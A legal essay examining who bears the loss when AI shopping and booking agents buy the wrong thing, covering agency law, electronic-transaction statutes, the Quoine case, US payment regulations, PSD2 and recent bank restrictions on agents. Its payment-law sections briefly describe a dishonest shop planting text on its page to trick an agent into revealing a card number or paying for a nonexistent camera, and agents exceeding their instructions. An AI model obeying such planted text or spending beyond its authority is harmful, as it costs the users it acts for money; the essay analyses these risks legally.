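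To ratify a transaction, the principal must accept all of it, so the buyer can't ratify five apples and reject the other 495. The principal must also know the material facts. If a traveller doesn't reply to the message "Flight booked, $540", the silence is weak evidence of approval because the message didn't mention the connection. Checking in after reading the full itinerary is much stronger evidence.

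A buyer can ratify an unauthorised purchase by approving it later, which makes it binding. Disapproving of an authorised purchase afterwards doesn't make it unauthorised, so a buyer who changes their mind has no argument from agency law, though they may have a right to return the goods under the shop's policy or consumer law.

### Whether software can be an agent

All of this assumes a legal agent, and an AI agent may not be one. A principal or an agent must be a person, and Powell, writing in the *Duke Law & Technology Review*, notes that the Restatement treats computer programs as mere instruments of the people who use them. The Restatement's definition of agency also requires the agent to agree to act. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, adds that courts will probably not treat AI agents as independent legal actors, for the practical reasons that they can't pay damages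 or appear in court.

Treating an AI agent as a tool is often worse for the user than treating it as a legal agent. A principal can argue that a human agent exceeded their instructions, and the seller then needs apparent authority or some other ground to hold the principal to the contract. If the AI agent is only a tool, the buyer can't make that argument, because the order for 500 apples is the buyer's own. The buyer then has to seek relief under the law of mistake.

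Several writers prefer to use agency law. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) considers several analogies for AI, including products, animals and "electronic persons", and finds agency the best fit. Under its approach, those responsible for an AI system would be liable for its wrongs, as employers are for the wrongs of their employees. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes updating agency law step by step, without giving AI legal personhood, and creating a new kind of venue to hear disputes.

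The requirement that an agent hold a belief may be less of an obstacle than it seems. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, argue that courts have never been able to look inside anyone's mind, so they infer intent from conduct. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Section 2.02 similarly refers to how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read an instruction. A court could apply that standard to a program without deciding whether the program believes anything.

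Sceptics also have good arguments. Desai (2026) suggests that calls to treat software agents as human agents may stem partly from the shared word "agent", which computer scientists adopted for their own purposes. Human agents also owe duties that software can't owe in any ordinary sense. Under sections 8.01 and 8.02, they must act loyally and not take benefits from third parties in connection with the principal's business. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have thought hard about incomplete instructions but much less about loyalty and third parties. A consumer who hears that a shopping program is "your agent" may assume that it takes no commissions, though nobody has promised that. Lee's *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* finds many people on each side.

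It seems best to separate agency law's rules for reading instructions from its duties and liabilities. The rules are useful whether or not software is a legal agent, because a court or a developer can use them to judge whether a purchase fitted the request. The duties and liabilities need a person or a company to bear them, which could be the user or the agent's provider. In California, a law in force since January 2026 already stops an AI system's developers and users, and anyone who has altered it, from escaping liability by blaming the software (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026).

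### The rules for electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law from 1999, dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. The official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool, despite the word "agent". But the drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to adapt the definition.

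Section 14 settles whether a contract can exist at all. The Massachusetts Legislature's enacted version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. According to the commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A buyer therefore can't escape the apple order just because no human saw it. Other law still determines what the terms are and whether a mistake undoes them.

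Section 10 covers changes and errors in transmission, and its best-known provision protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system. If a shopper types 500 apples instead of 5 into a grocer's ordering system, the shopper can cancel, provided the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must also notify the grocer promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the apples and not have benefited from them. A confirmation screen removes this protection, so shops have a reason to provide one.

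The protection covers only errors that individuals make themselves, so it does not help a buyer whose own agent turned 5 into 500. A different rule might help if the buyer and grocer had agreed on a procedure for detecting changes, such as a call to confirm unusually large orders. The buyer could then cancel if only the grocer failed to follow the procedure and the call would have caught the error. Few households have such an agreement with a grocer, so most buyers would be left with the general law of mistake.

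The flight fits even less well. Nothing went wrong in transmission, since the airline received exactly the booking that the agent chose.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

In many common-law countries, a party who made a serious mistake about a contract's terms can sometimes escape the contract by showing that the other side knew of the mistake. When programs make the contract, it is hard to say who could have known. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, dealt with this problem in a dispute over trades made one night on a cryptocurrency exchange at prices far from the market rate.

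Quoine ran the exchange and did most of the routine buying and selling that kept it liquid, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but, through an oversight, did not update this program, so it could no longer fetch outside prices. The list of open orders gradually thinned out. On 19 April, because the list was nearly empty, the exchange's software classed two customers as at risk of being unable to repay their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

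The seller was B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written the firm's program to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that the contracts were valid although nobody had known about them when they were made. Quoine argued that if the traders had met face to face, B2C2 would have realised that the buyers had made a mistake. The majority called this comparison artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade by program and had not agreed to a final check of each deal before it went through.

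The majority looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority traced each trade back to the person who had written the rule. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set the price to exploit that. It also considered anything that he, or anyone running the program, learned before the trades.

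Quoine's defence failed because Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. The majority also held that the customers' mistake could not support the defence, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly and were not mistaken about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen's email to Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" suggested an answer, but the majority thought it showed only what he knew afterwards. Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades, given that no innocent third party had acquired the bitcoin.

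The majority's view on forming contracts applies easily to language-model agents, since their users also choose to buy without seeing each deal. Its test for knowledge is much harder to apply, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. Even with the randomness switched off, nobody has written a rule for what to pay for a particular camera, whereas Boonen chose the number 10. The model's developer, the company that built the shopping agent and the user all influence the purchase, but perhaps none of them knew the price. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count in such a case. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer with "a mind of its own".

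What people learn before the contract may become more important. Suppose a user sees that an agent has found $900 laptops on sale for $9 and lets it order 40. That user knows enough under either judgment. If the user is asleep but the agent's log contains the line "this price is probably an error", a court would have to decide whether the user counts as knowing it. The law commonly attributes what a human employee learns at work to the employer, so a court might do the same here. Under Mance's test, the court would not have to decide this, because the test depends on what a reasonable person would have thought. But the test would also leave sellers and buyers less certain that a completed deal will stand.

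*Quoine* would probably not help the traveller, because the mistake about the connection concerned whether the ticket was usable, and the airline had no reason to know of it. The buyer of the apples has a better case, since quantity is a term of the contract, but would still need to show that the grocer knew or should have known about the mistake.

### American rulings on AI agents

Two American cases concern authority but do not decide whether an agent's purchase binds its user. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, which had been logging into Amazon accounts at the account holders' request. PYMNTS reports that the users' permission was not enough, because Amazon had not authorised the agent's access. The case was before an appeals court in June. If the ruling stands, a shop can refuse access to an agent that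 a buyer has authorised.

The other case concerns Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the screening tool functioned as the employers' agent, which could make Workday directly liable. Chang (2026) argues that this theory survives the federal employment regulator's withdrawal of its guidance on AI in hiring, because the theory rests on the Restatement. The court did not need to treat software as a person, since any liability would fall on Workday, a company.

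A similar approach could let a traveller claim against the company that provides a booking agent. Goodwin expects courts to decide such claims case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

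## United States payment law: when the customer pays for an agent's excess

A traveller who wants the $540 back will probably ask the bank before suing anyone. The bank must decide whether the payment was unauthorised under the rules for that type of payment, which is a narrower question than a court would face in a claim against the agent's provider. Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all fifty states have adopted, covers wire transfers and most payments that businesses send electronically from their accounts.

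### Regulation E's test

Regulation E carries out the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. According to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a transfer is unauthorised only if it meets three conditions:

- Somebody other than the consumer started it.
- That person had no actual authority to start it.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

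A transfer that a consumer sends to a scammer fails the first condition, because the consumer started it. If a roommate takes the consumer's debit card without asking and uses it to pay the consumer's own electricity bill, that transfer probably fails the third condition.

On these conditions alone, the buyer of the apples would have a fair case, because the agent had no actual authority to order 500. But the regulation has an exception that covers most cases of this kind. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer *furnished* the access device to the person who started it. An access device is a card, code or other means of reaching the account that the consumer can use to start transfers. The exception ends once the consumer has told the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised.

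Under comment 2(m)-2 of the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the official commentary on the regulation, a consumer who gives an access device and some authority to a relative or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority. If the aunt in the earlier example had lent her nephew a debit card for a $40 dinner and he had spent $700 on wine, she would owe the whole $700. She could try to recover it from her nephew, but not from the bank.

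The reasoning resembles the case for apparent authority. The bank never heard what the aunt told her nephew, and she chose whom to trust. But comment 2(m)-2 is harsher on her. A wine merchant who relies on apparent authority must have reasonably believed that the buyer was entitled to order. The bank needs no such belief, so the aunt would owe the money even if the purchase looked unusual.

To end her liability for the agent's payments, the customer must notify the bank. If a traveller cancels a trip in the agent's app on Wednesday and the agent books a flight on Thursday, she has withdrawn the agent's authority but may still owe the bank for the ticket. If the agent logs in with her password, the bank can't easily stop the agent's payments without stopping hers, so she also needs a new password.

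By contrast, Comment 2(m)-3 treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person who started it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The CFPB's FAQs apply this to a caller who pretends to work for the consumer's bank and persuades the consumer to read out a confirmation code. Handing over the code in this way does not count as furnishing an access device.

Under Regulation E, therefore, how a person obtained the device matters much more than what they later did with it. This works well enough for thieves and relatives. But an AI agent usually gets its credentials legitimately and goes wrong later, and the cause may be that a third party deceived it.

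### What is at stake

If a transfer is unauthorised, section 1005.6 of the regulation limits what the consumer can owe. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen access device:

| When the consumer tells the bank | The most the consumer can owe |
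|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for transfers within the 60 days, plus all later transfers until the report |

The middle limit is less simple than the table suggests. If A is the total of unauthorised transfers in the first two business days, and B is the total after that which a prompt report would have prevented, then:

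amount owed = the smaller of $500 and (the smaller of $50 and A) + B

In Benton's examples, a consumer learns of a theft on Monday and reports it on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the consumer owes $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the consumer owes $150. The thief takes $700 in both cases, but the second consumer's delay does less damage. The bank must prove that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers.

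Carelessness does not raise these limits. Somebody who writes the PIN on a debit card, loses the card and reports the loss the next day owes at most $50 of what a thief spends. The aunt chose her nephew with care, but no limit applies to her because his purchase is not unauthorised. Under the same reading, a consumer who carefully researches and chooses an agent is less protected than one who loses a card with the PIN written on it. Card networks often promise zero liability on debit cards, but as Benton notes, that promise also covers only unauthorised transactions.

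The burden of proof partly offsets this. Under 15 U.S.C. 1693g(b), the bank must show that a disputed transfer was authorised, and the Consumer Bankers Association notes that if it can't, the consumer is not liable. A record of a correct password is weak proof by itself, because the traveller, the traveller's agent or a thief could have typed it. Some banks have found it hard to tell agents from customers when the agents use customers' credentials, according to an Axios report that Banking Dive cites.

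A customer who complains that "my agent bought the wrong thing" gives the bank much of the proof it needs to hold the customer liable, because the customer has admitted giving the agent access. A customer who has no idea how the payment happened may be in a stronger position, since the bank then has to rule out theft. Banks therefore have a good reason to want agents to identify themselves.

### Fitting an AI agent into the definition

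In January the bankers' association still listed it as an open question whether giving an agent access to an account amounts to furnishing an access device. The question is difficult partly because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A consumer might therefore argue that the exception cannot apply, because they never furnished anything to a person.

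However, the main definition also requires a person other than the consumer to have started the transfer. If the agent is merely a tool, the consumer used it to start the transfer, so the claim fails this condition. If the agent or the company that runs it counts as that other person, the exception applies and the claim still fails. To win, the consumer needs to identify someone else who started the transfer and did not receive the device from the consumer, such as a thief or possibly a dishonest shop.

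The consumer has a stronger argument when the agent pays with a token. An access device is a means of access that *the consumer* can use. A debit card number plainly qualifies, and the CFPB's commentary also lists PINs and telephone transfer codes. But suppose a bank issues a token that works only when the agent's software signs the request. The consumer can't use that token to pay for anything, so it is arguably not an access device, and the consumer has not furnished one. The bank would then have to show that the agent had actual authority to buy 500 apples. The limits on liability would also change, because the $50 and $500 tiers do not apply when an unauthorised transfer involves no access device. A consumer who reports such a transfer within 60 days of the statement owes nothing.

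Banks can reasonably reply that the consumer logged in, read the agent's access request and approved the token, which in practice gave the agent a means of access. The bank also knows no more about the consumer's private instructions than it would if the consumer had shared a password. A court could easily prefer this view. The alternative would leave banks with more risk when customers connect agents safely than when they hand over their passwords, and would discourage banks from issuing tokens.

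The company that provides the agent may also have duties under Regulation E. According to the CFPB's FAQs, a non-bank company counts as a "financial institution" if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. It must then investigate and correct errors, much as a bank must. An agent provider that issues its own payment credential might qualify. Errors include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. The buyer's bank can argue that the transfer was correct because it sent exactly the sum the grocer requested. That argument would be harder to make for a provider whose own software changed 5 to 500, although the FAQs do not mention agents and no court appears to have ruled on this.

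#### When an honest agent is misled

One way the dishonest shop could cheat the buyer is to put text on its page that tricks the agent into revealing the card number, which the fraudster uses the next day. That payment looks unauthorised. In one of the CFPB's examples, a consumer shares account details with a merchant and keeps full protection when a fraudster hacks the merchant's computers and uses them. The reason is that sharing details with one company does not furnish them to whoever steals them.

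In the other version, the agent keeps the card number secret but pays the shop $400 for the imaginary camera. The buyer's agent started the transfer with credentials the buyer gave it, so the buyer probably bears the loss. The buyer can argue that the shop really started the transfer by manipulating the agent. But if the same page had fooled a consumer directly, the consumer would have no claim for an unauthorised transfer under Regulation E, and it would be odd to protect people more when the page fools their software. The outcome could therefore depend on whether the fraudster took the card number or the money, even though the lie and the loss are the same.

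In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a lawyer who writes for banks, considers another argument a customer might make. An agent uses the customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets, and Lande asks whether the customer could claim to have been fraudulently led to believe, when handing over the card, that the agent would never do this. The claim would rarely succeed, because an ordinary malfunction is not fraud. It might succeed if the provider had advertised a quantity limit that it knew did not exist.

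Lande also expects consumers to have trouble showing that they received no benefit. The victim of the dishonest shop got nothing, so easily meets this condition. The apple buyer did want five of the 500 apples received, and it is unclear whether that small benefit defeats the whole claim.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the card issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. The main difference is that use counts as unauthorised only if the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A cardholder can therefore be liable for a purchase by an agent that had no actual authority, if someone reasonably believed that it did. Like comment 2(m)-2, the official commentary on Regulation Z also makes a cardholder liable when a person with permission to use the card exceeds that permission.

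Use of a card counts as unauthorised only if the cardholder also received no benefit from it, and courts have interpreted "benefit" broadly. The bankers' association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting somebody else be a secondary user on his account. The court held that he could not claim unauthorised use because the payments were a benefit. A shopping agent that pays its users cashback could raise the same problem.

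Card contracts have similar rules. Citibank's credit card agreement makes cardholders pay for transactions by people they allow to use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible for those Transactions".

A credit card user whose agent was misled has a somewhat better argument than a debit card user. The dishonest shop can't claim a reasonable belief in the agent's authority, because it knew it was deceiving the agent. The commentary on Regulation Z also extends unauthorised use to transactions that somebody initiates through fraud, even if that person did not obtain the card by fraud. The wording for debit cards is narrower. The issuer would reply that the agent initiated the payment honestly.

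### Business payments and wires

Under Article 4A, if the bank and the customer have agreed on a security procedure, such as a code or a telephone call, and an order passes it, the order binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure.

A customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from somebody it had entrusted with payments nor from somebody who got the means to send it from a source the customer controlled. A company that has given an agent its banking credentials will struggle to prove either point.

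Businesses have one protection that consumers generally lack. The bank must follow a business customer's written instructions restricting which payment orders to accept, unless an instruction conflicts with their written agreement or arrives too late for the bank to act on it. For example, a company could instruct its bank to refuse any payment over $1,000 to a new supplier, but that limit would not bind the bank if the company gave it only to the agent.

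The security procedure checks who sent an order, but usually not whether the order makes sense. Under the Citi online user agreement, for example, security procedures verify that a request is authorised and are not meant to detect errors in its content. Under Article 4A, a customer can avoid liability for a mistaken amount if the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching such errors, the customer followed it, and the bank did not. Without such a procedure, the customer bears the loss from an error such as a misplaced zero.

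The four purchases give much the same result under all three sets of rules. The table shows whether a buyer who gave the agent working credentials could get the money back from the bank *by claiming that the payment was unauthorised*.

| Purchase | Regulation E | Regulation Z | Article 4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable flight | No | Probably not | No |
| Wrong quantity | Probably not | Probably not, though the odd quantity weakens apparent authority | No, unless the bank skipped an agreed check for errors |
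| Misled agent | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not |
| Change of mind | No | No | No |

The rules for consumers and businesses differ more when somebody steals credentials from the agent's company. Regulation E or Z would usually protect a consumer. A business would have to show that the thief did not get the credentials from a source the business controlled, and its choice of agent provider would be part of that argument. A buyer who loses a dispute over authorisation may still have a separate complaint about the goods, which is usually easier to pursue if the buyer paid by credit card.

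### The banks respond

Lande had warned in January that banks might end up underwriting agents' mistakes. In October several large banks moved to restrict or block agents. Bank of America said on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). JPMorgan Chase told investors that it would block outside agents while it built its own protections, and warned of "rogue agents" that might number in the thousands. Citi would not let third-party agents log in or make transactions, but customers could still give certain data-sharing services read-only access. By 19 October, four of the biggest US banks were blocking agents that used a customer's login (PYMNTS, 2026, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*).

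On 20 November, PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reported that Citi had added terms on agents to its online agreement. According to a report on a South Korean news site, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms, after JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America did, and Wells Fargo's new terms were due to take effect on 24 November.

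In its new Section H, Citi cautions customers against using outside agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". The customer is responsible when the agent misreads an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The customer must monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no duty to investigate the agent's authority, even if an action contradicts the customer's prompt.

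The definition of an agent is broad enough to include software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for a customer. This could cover an old-fashioned budgeting program that logs in to download transactions. Citi's own AI tools are exempt.

The banks have a sound argument against refunding every mistake an agent makes. They can't see the prompt, didn't choose the agent, and can't improve it, and such refunds would give the agent's maker less reason to prevent the next mistake. Bank of America also wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and says it is working with agent providers so that customers don't lose track of funds an agent has moved.

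Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Many customers leave money in checking accounts that pay almost nothing, and an agent could move it every night to an account that pays more. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which puts the average rate on US checking accounts at 0.1%, against 3.3% to 5% elsewhere. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. A bank with that much to lose would probably welcome a reason to exclude agents, though its worries about liability may still be sincere.

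### Whether a contract can shift the loss

A bank can't use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Section 1693l prohibits "any provision which constitutes a waiver of any right" that the act confers, and the CFPB adds that an agreement with terms restricting those rights violates the act. But the ban protects only rights that consumers already have, so a contract can state that the consumer bears a loss that Regulation E already leaves with them.

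Each clause of Citi's terms therefore has to be judged separately. The clause making customers responsible when an agent exceeds its authority is close to comment 2(m)-2, so it changes little if the customer has furnished the agent with an access device. The exception for applicable law gives Citi a further defence.

The clause on leaked credentials is much harder to reconcile with Regulation E. If the login details that a customer gave an agent are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will treat whatever anyone does with them as authorised by the customer. Yet the CFPB treats the transfer as unauthorised in its example of the hacked merchant, where the facts are much the same. The clause also lacks the exception for applicable law that appears later in the same section.

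Two other terms in Citi's agreement could conflict with the act in some disputes. The regulation requires a bank to investigate promptly when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer, so Citi can't refuse to investigate merely because an agent was involved. An older part of the agreement makes Citi's records conclusive about any use of a customer's login "unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary". But the bank has the burden of proof in a dispute over an unauthorised consumer transfer, and a contract can't shift that burden to the customer.

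The same agreement also covers sole proprietors and small businesses. Regulation E protects only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so section 1693l does not protect them. Article 4A also limits contracting out of its rules on security procedures, but those rules favour the bank more than the consumer rules do.

An unenforceable clause can still harm a customer who reads it after a theft and so never makes a claim. A large bank that tells customers they have no claim when the law gives them one could breach the federal ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. Customers can pursue the agent's provider instead, but people at the symposium behind the bankers' association's paper doubted that many would bring small claims, given the cost and the arbitration clauses that block group lawsuits. Financial services lawyers expect the growing use of agents to test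 consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Albu reports that regulators at first privately welcomed the banks' October restrictions, although officials thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that by 7 December regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for agents. A regulator can approve of a bank keeping agents out of its accounts and still object when the bank charges a customer for a theft that Regulation E requires the bank to cover.

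## European and British payment law: consent, deception and refunds

Under Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Britain adopted the same test as an EU member and has kept it in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. The American rules, by contrast, depend largely on how someone obtained a card or password.

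PSD2 has no equivalent of the American exception for customers who give an access device to someone who then exceeds their authority. A buyer whose agent orders 500 apples can therefore argue that they agreed to buy five and never consented to this payment. The bank will reply that the buyer consented to anything the agent bought within the limit.

### What the payer agreed to

Article 64 allows the payer to consent in advance to a single payment or a series of payments, so an agent may buy a flight on Tuesday under a consent given on Monday. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the notes of a meeting in June, records the view that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. That fairly describes the agent's legal status, but payers can already consent in advance.

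It is harder to work out what customers consented to when they set up an agent. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, contrasts authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details with a wider discretion to choose who gets paid. It finds that the rules don't make clear which of these a customer grants. A gym membership is clear because the payee and purpose define the series of payments, whereas an instruction like "buy what the house needs" barely defines one.

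The consent must also take the form that the payer has agreed with their own bank or card issuer. *AI Powered Payment Agents*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, points out that it may not be enough for a cardholder to agree with a shop, or with the agent's provider, that the agent can use the card. On a strict reading, this rule could make even a satisfactory purchase unauthorised if the issuer never agreed to accept consent through an agent. Customers whose agents bought the wrong thing could therefore argue that the payment was unauthorised.

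A strict reading can also produce odd results when an agent slightly exceeds its limit. Participants at the roundtable discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. If the agent buys it, the payment is arguably unauthorised because the buyer consented to £200 at most, and the buyer could claim back the full £202 even though the agent overspent by only £2.

Payers can withdraw consent to a series of payments, and later payments in the series are then unauthorised. A traveller who cancels a trip in the agent's app on Wednesday therefore has a better argument that Thursday's booking was unauthorised than under the American rules, where the bank has to receive notice. The bank would probably answer that the traveller must withdraw consent through the bank, because the traveller and the bank agreed how consent would be given.

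### What a record of the payment proves

If a customer denies authorising a payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical breakdown. But the bank's record that somebody used the card or login is "not necessarily" sufficient by itself to show that the payer authorised the payment, or was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

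PSD2 treats authentication and consent separately. If an agent logs in with the traveller's own password and codes, the traveller can still deny having consented, and the bank would need other evidence, such as a message from the traveller telling the agent to book.

The words "not necessarily" allow a court to find the log convincing if the customer can't plausibly explain how anyone else could have paid. A customer who says that an agent made the payment has a plausible explanation, but has also admitted giving the agent some kind of permission. The dispute is then about what that permission covered rather than who made the payment.

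### Refunds and careless customers

A bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the money leaves the account.

Customers may have to bear up to €50 (£35 in Britain) of the loss from a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. But they bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they failed to protect their credentials deliberately or through gross negligence. PSD2's preamble gives the example of keeping a PIN next to the card where others can easily find it. A cardholder who does that and reports the theft promptly could bear the whole loss in Europe, but would owe at most $50 in the United States.

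This matters to people who give an agent their bank password. Ashurst notes that customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and that bank contracts usually forbid sharing them. Typing a password into an agent's settings is a deliberate act, so a bank could argue that the customer intentionally broke the rule. According to Coyle, British ombudsman decisions show that giving someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN may make the resulting payments authorised. Either way, the customer may bear the same loss as under the American rule on furnished devices.

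A customer who connects the agent with a token avoids much of this, and the bank then has to rely on arguing that the customer consented to the payment.

If the bank did not require strong customer authentication, even a careless customer also bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that uses an exemption to skip authentication for an agent's small purchases therefore takes on more of the risk, which may make it reluctant to use the exemptions.

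### A refund for an unexpected amount

Article 76 is the closest that European payment law comes to a test of intent. It entitles payers to a refund of some payments that they *did* authorise. The payment must have been initiated by or through the payee, and two further conditions apply:

- The authorisation did not specify the exact amount.
- The amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending, their contract with the bank and the circumstances.

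Suppose a guest leaves a card number with a hotel to cover extras. The guest's extras usually come to about €40, but the hotel later charges €900. The guest permitted the hotel to charge the card but never agreed to an amount, and nobody with that history would expect €900. The guest has eight weeks to claim the full €900 back from the bank.

A bank's log can show what the guest permitted, but showing what the guest expected requires evidence about the guest. The Article 76 test resembles the reasonable reading in agency law, except that it depends on what the payer could reasonably expect to pay rather than on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. The guest doesn't have to show that the hotel misunderstood anything or behaved badly.

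The burden of proof also shifts to the payer, who must prove that both conditions are met if the bank asks. That seems sensible because the payer, unlike the bank, knows what they agreed with the hotel.

How much Article 76 helps the principal of an AI agent depends first on how the agent pays. The article does not cover a bank transfer that the agent sends from the principal's account, because the payment starts on the payer's side. Card payments usually reach the bank through the shop, so they may be covered even though an agent's purchase is not a merchant-initiated transaction.

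The condition about the exact amount is harder to apply. The grocer's page shows a total when the agent checks out, so if the agent's order is the authorisation, it specified an exact amount and Article 76 doesn't apply. If the buyer's earlier instruction is the authorisation, it contained only a ceiling, and Article 76 might apply. To prove that the buyer authorised 500 apples, the bank would probably rely on the earlier instruction, and so concede that the buyer never specified the exact amount. This argument for a refund seems untested, and the bank could answer that the buyer's spending limit shows what they were prepared to pay.

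Even a buyer who wins that argument is protected only against an unexpectedly high amount. The traveller expected to pay up to $600 and the flight cost $540, so this protection doesn't cover the useless connection. It doesn't cover the nonexistent camera either, if $400 is a normal price for a camera.

Payers have a stronger right when the payee collects a direct debit in euros, because they can reclaim the money within eight weeks without giving a reason. A buyer who pays the grocer this way could get the money for the apples back from the bank, but the grocer could still sue for the price if the contract stands.

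### When a customer consents because of a lie

A person who pays a fraudster has usually consented to the payment in every sense the rules recognise. In March 2018 a fraudster convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that he was working with the authorities to protect their savings. She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She later sued the bank, arguing that it should have refused her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being defrauded.

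Philipp relied on the *Quincecare* duty, named after an earlier case in which a company's chairman misused money from its account. Under that duty, a bank that has reasonable grounds to believe a customer's agent is trying to defraud the customer must check before carrying out the agent's instruction.

The UK Supreme Court rejected her argument in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, started from the bank's basic duty to follow its customer's instructions promptly, whether or not they are wise. He explained the *Quincecare* duty as an application of agency law. An agent has no actual authority to defraud the principal, and a bank with good reason to suspect fraud can't rely on the agent's apparent authority, so if it pays anyway, it may be acting without a valid instruction. Philipp had given the instruction herself, so no agent's authority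 was in doubt, and it was still her instruction even though the fraudster had deceived her.

The court left it to regulators and Parliament to decide whether banks should compensate such victims. It did let her continue with a narrower claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money after learning of the fraud.

If an AI agent is only a tool, the misled agent's payment is the buyer's own instruction, and the buyer is in the same position as Philipp. If a court applied agency law instead, a bank with strong reasons to suspect that a fraudster had taken control of the agent might have to check with the buyer before paying. This check would help the buyer only if the bank had some warning, which an ordinary $400 payment to a shop would rarely provide.

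### Britain's reimbursement rules

Parliament had already told the Payment Systems Regulator to require reimbursement for authorised push payment fraud, and the rules took effect on 7 October 2024. They cover consumers, charities and very small businesses that pay by bank transfer from one UK account to another. They would still not cover Philipp's payments, because she sent them abroad.

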